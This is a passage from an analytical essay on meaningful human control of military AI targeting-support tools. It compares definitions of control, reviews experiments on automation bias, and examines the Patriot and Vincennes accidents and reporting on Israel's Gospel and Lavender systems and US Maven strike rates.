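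A headquarters can satisfy one condition without the other. If a commander knows about the grain stores and approves the list anyway, tracing is satisfied, but tracking fails because the flour store is still destroyed. A checking routine might satisfy tracking by catching every flour store, but fail tracing because everyone who understood it has moved to another post and nobody would notice if it stopped working. Tracking protects the people near the warehouse more directly, but it is harder to achieve because it has to hold for each relevant fact, while one well-informed person can be enough for tracing.

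Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He controls the temperature of his office when he sets the thermostat to 72°F, even though the thermostat can't respond to the fact that a cold room would make a visiting colleague ill. If he forgets the colleague, the fault is his, and he was still in control. Likewise, no law requires weapons to respond to moral reasons, because the law applies to people. This is a good objection to applying the tracking condition to a machine by itself. It is weaker when the system includes the people around the machine, as it must in decision support. Wood could have remembered the colleague and turned up the heating, and the commander needs a similar chance to learn about the flour.

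### Control spread over the targeting process

Ekelhof argues that most of the debate mistakenly focuses on the moment a weapon is used. Diplomats concentrate on a weapon's "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, although much of the selecting happens earlier in the targeting cycle. Software used in those earlier phases can influence the outcome as much as software in a missile, and possibly more. She compares studying only the use of the weapon to assembling a jigsaw puzzle while looking at one corner through a straw.

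On this view, people and machines form a chain in which each limits what later ones can do. Ekelhof expects that good software could increase human control by helping commanders understand the area better. She also cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. This is evidence for her approach, although those missions involved remotely piloted aircraft, not target-ranking software.

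Ekelhof's account would accept a pilot who releases a bomb on coordinates supplied by others and knows almost nothing about the building, so long as other people exercised control earlier. Horowitz and Scharre accept this too, whereas ICRAC's demand for full awareness would forbid it if the pilot counts as the operator. The danger is that each person controls part of the process and nobody judges whether the building should be attacked. Ekelhof acknowledges that poorly planned use of software could lead to a lack of accountability. Roff and Moyes limit how far control can be spread, arguing that orders from the operational or strategic level cannot replace a judgement about the attack itself. The tracking exercise offers a practical way to check a chain of control. For each fact that matters, someone should be able to name the link that would detect a change.

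### Extended control for decision support

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies the concept directly to decision support. It starts from three roles a person should play in the use of a weapon: catching failures, being accountable, and acting as a moral agent. Catching failures matters most with decision support, and an approver cannot do it without the time and information to detect an error.

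Their condition adapts the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which asks that people be able to assess whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets and to intervene. For decision support they require that decision-makers be in a position to do four things:

1. assess whether what the software claims to perceive is true;
2. form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations;
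3. evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
4. filter the information and advice it provides.

For the depot, this means checking that the building stores ammunition, judging whether to attack it tonight, estimating what the explosion would do to the nearest houses, and being able to reject the recommendation.

Amoroso and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to support meaningful human control. Designers should build interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are likely to be relying too heavily on the system. Armed forces should specify who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism" as well as how to operate the system, partly to counter automation bias and the habit of accepting advice only when it confirms what one already thought. They would prefer a treaty that requires these measures and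 regard national military manuals as second best.

They see lack of time as the main obstacle. Time may be short because of the threat itself, as when a nuclear missile would arrive within half an hour, or because superiors demand more targets, as anonymous sources in the Israeli military described to journalists. Faster software does not necessarily help, because people still need time to check its output.

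Extended control forbids approving the warehouse on its score alone, even if an authorised officer clicks the button and the building turns out to be a lawful target. A rule that requires only a person in the loop would permit this. However, Amoroso and colleagues do not specify how much time a judgement needs or how reliable a check must be. No commander could personally verify the contents of forty depots in an evening. Either the force attacks fewer depots, or analysts do some of the checking and the condition has to apply to Ekelhof's whole chain.

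### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets rules on testing, interfaces and training. The Netherlands has instead adopted the campaigners' phrase and requires meaningful human control when its forces deploy autonomous weapons.

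The American wording is looser in several ways. A person can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the situation. The requirement concerns what a weapon's design allows, so an operator could have the opportunity to exercise judgement and not use it. It also applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a tool that only ranks warehouses.

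If the judgement made beforehand counts as appropriate, a commander could therefore send a weapon to hunt radars across a wide area for several hours with no way to recall it. ICRAC would forbid this because nobody could stop the attack. Roff and Moyes would forbid it unless all the strikes together counted as one attack.

The flexibility is sensible because a crew defending a ship against missiles cannot deliberate like a board reviewing a depot. But no one can tell from the phrase alone when a level of judgement is too low. A similar compromise has prevailed at the UN talks, where the working text now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states had come to find the older phrase too politicised.

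### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that control is the wrong standard for commanders. In Australian doctrine, control is authority over part of what other units do, and it concerns how they carry out orders. Command is broader and includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Hepworth and colleagues argue that, as machines become more autonomous, a standard based on control ties armed forces to micromanagement.

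They base their alternative on mission command, a leadership style that has roots in the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risks. Subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome, and have a duty to use their initiative when circumstances change.

Suppose a captain is ordered to stop shells reaching the enemy's guns and finds that the warehouse is empty. Under mission command, the captain might attack the railway bridge instead without asking. A machine given the same freedom could choose a target that no person had considered, as long as attacking it served the commander's purpose. Roff and Moyes would forbid that without a new human judgement. The American standard might permit it, depending on what level of human judgement counts as appropriate.

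However, mission command relies on things a captain has and a machine may not. The captain understands why the shells matter and would recognise that bombing flour does nothing to stop them. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, and a captain who abuses that trust can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this, judging that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. The analogy works better for choosing a route or the order of a search than for choosing what to destroy.

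### Control set in advance

Wood's main criticism is that requiring human control over "individual attacks" amounts to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By definition, nobody can direct such a weapon during an attack, so the requirement would prohibit all of them, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles. It might even prohibit a shell that scatters smaller munitions, if each one that lands counts as an attack. Some campaigners would not regard this as a criticism, since they share the view of Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control.

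Wood argues instead that people exercise control through the limits they set before launch, and need not approve each shot. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or sends it at night when farmers are indoors, and sets how certain the sensors must be before it fires. If the user wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and the weapon does so, it has extended the user's will.

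Wood then reverses the usual ranking of the two technologies. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance, because there will be no later opportunity. With decision support, the user sees the machine's recommendation first, and it affects everything they think afterwards. People who come to trust the software more than themselves hand over their will to it. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading" and argues that their users have no meaningful control, even if they approve every strike. His account thus permits an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall, but does not count these users' approval as control, although a simple human-in-the-loop rule would accept it.

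This contrast is too sharp. The person launching the anti-tank weapon needs to know where the farms are and when the farmers go home, and may get that information from decision support software. A hurried officer can also reuse yesterday's settings without thinking. Wood acknowledges that good design and training can make users of decision support better judges, so the difference depends at least as much on how people use a system as on its type. He also assumes throughout that those who deploy the weapons act in good faith.

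His idea of control also contains a tension. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is merely using it criminally, but elsewhere he requires users to be competent enough to foresee the outcome reasonably well. The second, stricter view is more useful because under the first, a commander who approved strikes on forty warehouses without reading the target files would have meaningful control of the bombs and be at fault only for negligence.

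Part of the dispute may rest on a misreading. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that the concept referred to the structures and rules people create to manage war, and never meant physical control over a weapon. Her view is close to Wood's on method, but in their paper she and Moyes still required a human judgement for each attack.

### Where the accounts agree and where they split

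Ekelhof compared the competing phrases in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) and found that the disputes were mostly at the margins. A year later, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she complained that nobody knew what meaningful human control meant in practice. Both observations are fair. The accounts use different words and set different thresholds, but they largely agree on four conditions:

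- **Knowledge.** Someone understands the aim, the target and its surroundings, and how the technology is likely to fail.
- **Time.** That person can think before the decision takes effect, while the information is still current.
- **Power to refuse.** The person can withhold or change the use of force, at least until launch.
- **A traceable person.** An identifiable human made the judgement and can be held responsible for it.

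Accounts of meaningful human control differ on when people must exercise it. Roff and Moyes require a human judgement at each attack. Wood allows people to exercise control entirely in advance, and the American standard and meaningful human command do not rule this out. Ekelhof looks for control throughout the process, and the tracking and tracing conditions specify no particular moment. The disagreement is partly about how much one attack can include. Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not settle how far apart the targets of a single attack may be or how long the attack may last, and Wood points out that the legal term "attack" can cover an operation larger than a single strike.

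The same disagreement applies to decision support, because analysts test each target against standards that a commander approved earlier. If control in advance is enough, a commander who approved a careful standard for ammunition depots controls the strike on a warehouse they have never heard of. If every attack needs its own judgement, someone must still consider that warehouse. Control in advance depends on how well the commander can predict later conditions, and a commander who approved the standard in March could not know which warehouse would be storing flour instead of ammunition by June.

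## How far people defer to machine advice

An analyst reviewing the warehouse in June could still discover that it holds flour, but only by looking for a mistake and being willing to contradict the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes both less likely. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice for one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

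Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a flour store because the software classified it as a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared. If the software has no category for tents, it won't flag the families camped in its yard, and an analyst who is used to warnings may not look for them.

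A high rate of agreement with a machine, like a perfect approval record, does not prove that anything is wrong. Assessing it means asking what the person's own judgement could have added.

### What a second judgement can add

Suppose an operator has to decide whether each of 100 buildings is an ammunition depot. Working alone, the operator classifies 80 correctly, and a tool classifies 90 correctly. If the operator always accepts the tool's answer, the pair gets 90 right, and the operator adds nothing to the tool's accuracy. If the operator always keeps their own answer, the pair gets only 80 right.

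To do better than 90, the operator must be right more than half the times they overrule the tool, because overruling a mistake adds one correct answer and overruling a correct answer removes one. This is difficult because the tool gives nine correct answers for every mistake. An operator who catches five of the ten mistakes but also rejects one in ten of the correct answers gains five and loses nine, so the operator and the tool together get 86 right.

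Disagreeing with the tool is not enough reason to overrule it. If the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the 100 buildings divide as follows.

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The operator and the tool disagree about 26 buildings, and the tool is right about 18 of them. Before overruling it, the operator therefore needs some sign that the building is one of the other eight. If the operator overrules the tool only when sure, say eight times, and is right six times, together they get 94 buildings right. An operator who could always tell which of the two was right would raise that to 98.

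These figures assume that the operator and the tool make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same satellite pictures, a flour store that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Suppose the operator is wrong about all ten buildings that the tool gets wrong, and about ten more. The operator is still right 80 times in 100, but the pair cannot be right more than 90 times, however careful the operator is. Only evidence that the tool lacks, such as a freight record, would help.

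Counting correct answers also gives every mistake the same weight. Bombing a flour store is usually worse than leaving a depot intact for another night, so a cautious operator could lower the pair's score and still prevent harm.

Operators can find it harder to catch a tool's mistakes when the tool is more accurate. If it is right 99 times in 100, the long run of correct answers gives them little reason to look for the one mistake. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

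### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

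Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would agree with the first answer about half the time, so participants probably changed their answer in a larger share of the rounds where the advice disagreed with it.

How readily people followed the AI's advice depended on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

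However, about half of the recommendations were correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve therefore shows how much the advice influenced people more clearly than how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

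Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the damage that bad advice can do. They had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had been reminded beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

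When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. In the laboratory, their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on first answers to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. Online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its physical presence made no difference in the laboratory, and online participants still reversed 65.1 percent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

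The participants used some judgment in deciding whether to defer to the robot. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed. People were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies". But they overestimated the robot. Online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves, although the experiment never showed them whether any of its answers were correct.

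Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to model real targeting procedures. Their task does resemble approving a target from a score in that the person cannot check the answer. But participants in the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment could compare the picture with a guide.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey, and looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment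 for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and trust in AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and its totals appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. (With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 516.) A cadet who was right from the start and then received correct advice would therefore count as having rejected it, and such cases may account for much of the reported aversion.

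Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion in two experiments, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the account of the Israeli officer who described adding nothing but a stamp of approval to Lavender's targets. Both could be accurate, because participants in a study know that researchers are watching and have no superior demanding more targets. Reluctance to follow a machine also does not show that a person can find its mistakes.

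In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and was presented as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. The cadets had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. However, an experiment of this size could miss a small effect, and the labels only named objects and did not recommend shooting.

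Surveys have asked serving officers how far they trust AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* drew on nearly 100 responses from Army and Navy officers. Stated trust is weaker evidence of deference than behaviour is, because an officer who says they are cautious may still approve whatever the system recommends.

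The experiments found different levels of deference, most likely because they differed in what participants could check. Holbrook's participants, who deferred most, had only a brief memory to check the robot's answer against. People in the easier aircraft rounds had a picture and a guide, and deferred less. The Australian cadets could watch a man take aim with a rifle. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is an inference, but it suggests that deference will be greatest where a tool scores something no picture can show, such as whether a person is a courier or what a warehouse contains.

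In most of these experiments, the machine gave only a verdict or a label. A language model can also give reasons in fluent prose. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, so experiments with one-word answers may underestimate how far people would defer to a language model.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how both failings can kill people. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the Patriot systems had identified both aircraft as enemy missiles. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was returning to base on 23 March when a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar,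 and fired in self-defence.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If a system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five, even though the system classified 99.9 percent of aircraft correctly.

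The machine made the original error in these shootdowns. Brookings judges that automation, and the speed of the automated action, was probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, although other systems might have prevented it. Horowitz and Kahn add that the friend-or-foe identification equipment failed, and that the organisation's established practice was to rely on the automated settings. The crews did not correct the error, but it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them when the Army had taught them to rely on those settings. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

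In the other accident, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of algorithm aversion. According to them, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. On that account, always deferring to the machine would have saved the passengers.

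In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on the software. He uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that the causes of military accidents can date back decades, to when contractors wrote the software with little input from the people who would use it. The two accounts of the Vincennes are compatible if Aegis held the right information but displayed it in a way a crew under stress could misread. In that case the machine's identification was sound, and both the display and the crew were at fault. The crew bears more of the blame if the display was clear.

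A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped in one of these accidents and done harm in the other. The crews needed a way to tell which situation they were in.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Training is the most common proposal, and the West Point results are encouraging, but they do not show that training made the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets also scored much higher in the practice rounds (77 percent correct, against 52 percent for the civilians) and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI, but background in AI did not itself predict who would follow wrong advice. Something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the cadets, perhaps military habits of decision-making.

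Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short introductory course makes people more deferential by moving them from no knowledge to a little. However, the curve compares different people at one time and does not follow anyone through a course. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes from a separate case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

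The evidence on explaining AI recommendations is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Hood (2023) found in a controlled study that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations more fully, although people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

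Reducing people's aversion to machine advice is an improvement only if the advice is worth following. For example, software assessing a warehouse might explain its recommendation by reporting that it counted eleven trucks and a guard post. The explanation would be true and would make the recommendation more convincing, but it would apply equally well to a flour store. A more useful explanation would add that the software has no information on what the trucks carried, so the analyst would know what to check.

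People are somewhat more likely to follow an adviser they are told is reliable. In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance that people changed their answer by about 1.7 percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser (human or AI) was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told, but the researchers had made the advice correct at random, so the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. An armed force that overstated a tool's testing could mislead people in the same way. These experiments also described the adviser only in general terms, so they do not show how people would respond to a separate confidence figure for each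 target.

The last remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 62 American cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets first chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their choice, in almost the same proportion whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group without advice, and the question was one of values, with no correct answer.

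Recording a judgement first is therefore not enough to prevent deference. It could still reduce deference, but neither study tested this, because neither included people who saw the advice before forming a view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring people to deliberate before the advice appears, or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

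Recording analysts' first judgements is also useful, because an armed force could then count how often they abandoned a correct answer after seeing the software's. The count would be most informative if the analysts had evidence that the software had not used.

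## Speed and volume of targets

Analysts need time to compare a recommendation with evidence the software has not used, and a fast tool can leave them very little. Suppose software proposes 100 sites a day and a team needs 20 minutes to review each one. Working one eight-hour shift a day, the team can review 24. After a week, 532 sites are waiting, and even if the software then stopped, the team would need about 22 more days to review them all. By then, a building that held ammunition may hold flour instead. The commander can add reviewers, shorten the reviews, let some sites through unreviewed, or limit how many the software proposes. Shortening the reviews is the easiest, because analysts can do it without an order.

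A fast tool also changes what happens when an analyst has no time to look for reasons. An analyst who builds a file on a warehouse needs a reason to propose it as a target, so without that time the warehouse stays off the list. If software proposes the warehouse, the analyst needs a reason to reject it, so it stays on the list.

Some officers wanted software to relieve a shortage of targets. Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and again in 2021. A book published in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. proposed a machine that would generate thousands of potential targets during a war and so remove the "human bottleneck". The journalist Yuval Abraham later identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

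### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and the Israeli military has spoken about it publicly. Aviv Kohavi, who led the military until 2023, said that its targeting directorate went from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in the war of May 2021. But only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel, or some 18 a day, so Kohavi's figure seems to describe the whole directorate, which had hundreds of staff, rather than the Gospel alone. A review of that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's data included examples of targets but none of non-targets, because the military had discarded the material that analysts examined and rejected. A model trained on such data has little from which to learn to recognize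 a non-target, such as a flour store.

Most of what is publicly known about the Lavender software comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by Abraham that drew on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. The list included junior members, whereas before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army had reserved targeted killings for senior operatives it had vetted.

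The officers said the army gave sweeping approval to use the list about two weeks into the war. Staff had first checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent correct. After that, nobody had to examine the intelligence behind a name. An officer might spend 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women.

Commanders changed the score at which someone became a target, and the list grew when they lowered it. At times they defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software also flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

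"Where's Daddy?" tracked the people on the list and alerted the military when they came home. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, says it was built to help the army attack people at night, when they were with their families. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and sometimes the target had left by then, leaving only his family in the house.

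If the officers are right, people made the choices that most affected how many civilians died: where to set the threshold, whether to attack homes, and how many deaths to accept. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said more generally that a machine works within the level of civilian harm that commanders have decided to accept, Military Times reported.

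### Ten percent of 37,000

If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people whom Lavender had marked by mistake. That estimate is rough because it comes from a sample. If the sample held 300 names, for example, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 through chance alone. The sample also covers the list only as it stood when staff checked it. When commanders lowered the threshold, they added people against whom the evidence was weaker, which probably raised the error rate. Staff counted a name as correct if their own intelligence linked the person to an armed group, but that intelligence could also be wrong, and such a link does not always make someone a lawful target.

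The figure of 3,700 is not the number of people killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his children.

According to +972, Lavender sometimes marked a man by mistake because he shared a militant's name or was using a phone that a militant had once owned. The officers' 20-second check that the target was male could not catch these errors, however carefully they did it.

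A few seconds can be enough to judge a target when the person is looking at the right evidence. The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, who in 2004 came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had no more time than the Israeli officers, but he could see the man's face, and that changed his mind.

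More targets mean more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. At ten percent, 50 targets a year would include five mistakes. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) calls the new practice "mass production targeting" and warns that even a low error rate would put thousands of civilian lives at risk. One of the officers said the army accepts the software's margin of error because nobody has time in wartime to examine every junior militant. Neither side has an error rate for human analysts working alone, which would show whether the software was less accurate than the method it replaced or just much faster.

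### Testimony, denials and documents

The Israeli military replied that some of the claims were baseless. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and The Conversation quotes it as calling Lavender "simply a database". The military added that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. But Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

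The directives set out what analysts must do, and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, so both accounts could be accurate on this point. The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether Lavender rated people, because the officers say that this was its purpose.

Later reporting has confirmed less than its quantity suggests. The Guardian's article, *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), appeared at almost the same time and relies on the same six officers' testimony, which +972 had shared with the newspaper. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, but their case study also relies on reports of how the systems were used.

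Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on material that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by accident, including personal data on residents of Gaza. That material mainly concerns another tool, which used phone signals to estimate how many people had left an area. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about Server in the Sky, software on board Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets in real time, and reported that the military had used it extensively over Gaza. Together, the two sets of documents are good evidence that AI helped find targets in Gaza, but they do not establish how long anyone spent reviewing each name.

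The military's own statements therefore support the claim that the Gospel and a database called Lavender exist. The list of 37,000 people, the ten percent error rate, the 20 seconds spent reviewing a target and the number of civilian deaths permitted all rest on testimony from six officers. Their testimony deserves weight because they were describing their own work in ways that reflect poorly on them. But six people cannot establish how common the practice was or how long it lasted.

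### Strike rate and review rate

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each takes about 333 team-hours, or 14 teams working around the clock for a day. The table repeats the calculation for other review times and for Gaza and Iran.

| Time per target | 1,000 targets | Lavender's 37,000 names | Gaza, 250 strikes a day | Iran, 342 strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours | 206 hours | 1.4 hours | 2 hours |
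| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 12,333 hours | 83 hours | 114 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 74,000 hours | 500 hours | 684 hours |

The Gaza rate comes from OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), which reported that Israel had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, including some 3,500 in the two weeks after a truce collapsed, or about 250 a day. Reviewing 250 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take three or four teams working round the clock. A directorate with hundreds of staff could have managed that, although it would also have had to review candidates that were never attacked. If officers really spent only 20 seconds on a name, the army probably had the people to spend longer but had decided that a junior militant was not worth the effort, which is close to what the officer who defended the practice said.

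Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, an average of 342 a day. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and states that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target or only displayed it on a map.

These averages are strike rates, and they do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because people can review a target long before it is struck. The United States chose when its campaign began, and the opening attack in a planned campaign consists mostly of deliberate targets. Before the war started, staff had therefore probably reviewed most of the targets struck in the first 24 hours. The figures for later weeks are more worrying, because by then the system could turn damage reports into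 new target lists within minutes, and nobody could have reviewed those targets before the war.

When a target is reviewed early, a file that was correct when the analyst closed it can be wrong by the day of the attack, as may have happened with the school at Minab. Strike totals do not show how long someone spent reviewing a target or how recently they did so, and an investigator needs both facts to judge the review.

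### Somalia before and after Maven

American strikes in Somalia allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after AI arrived. Maven's image recognition reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, compared the two years on either side of that date. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the analysis, and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the counts. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

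| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

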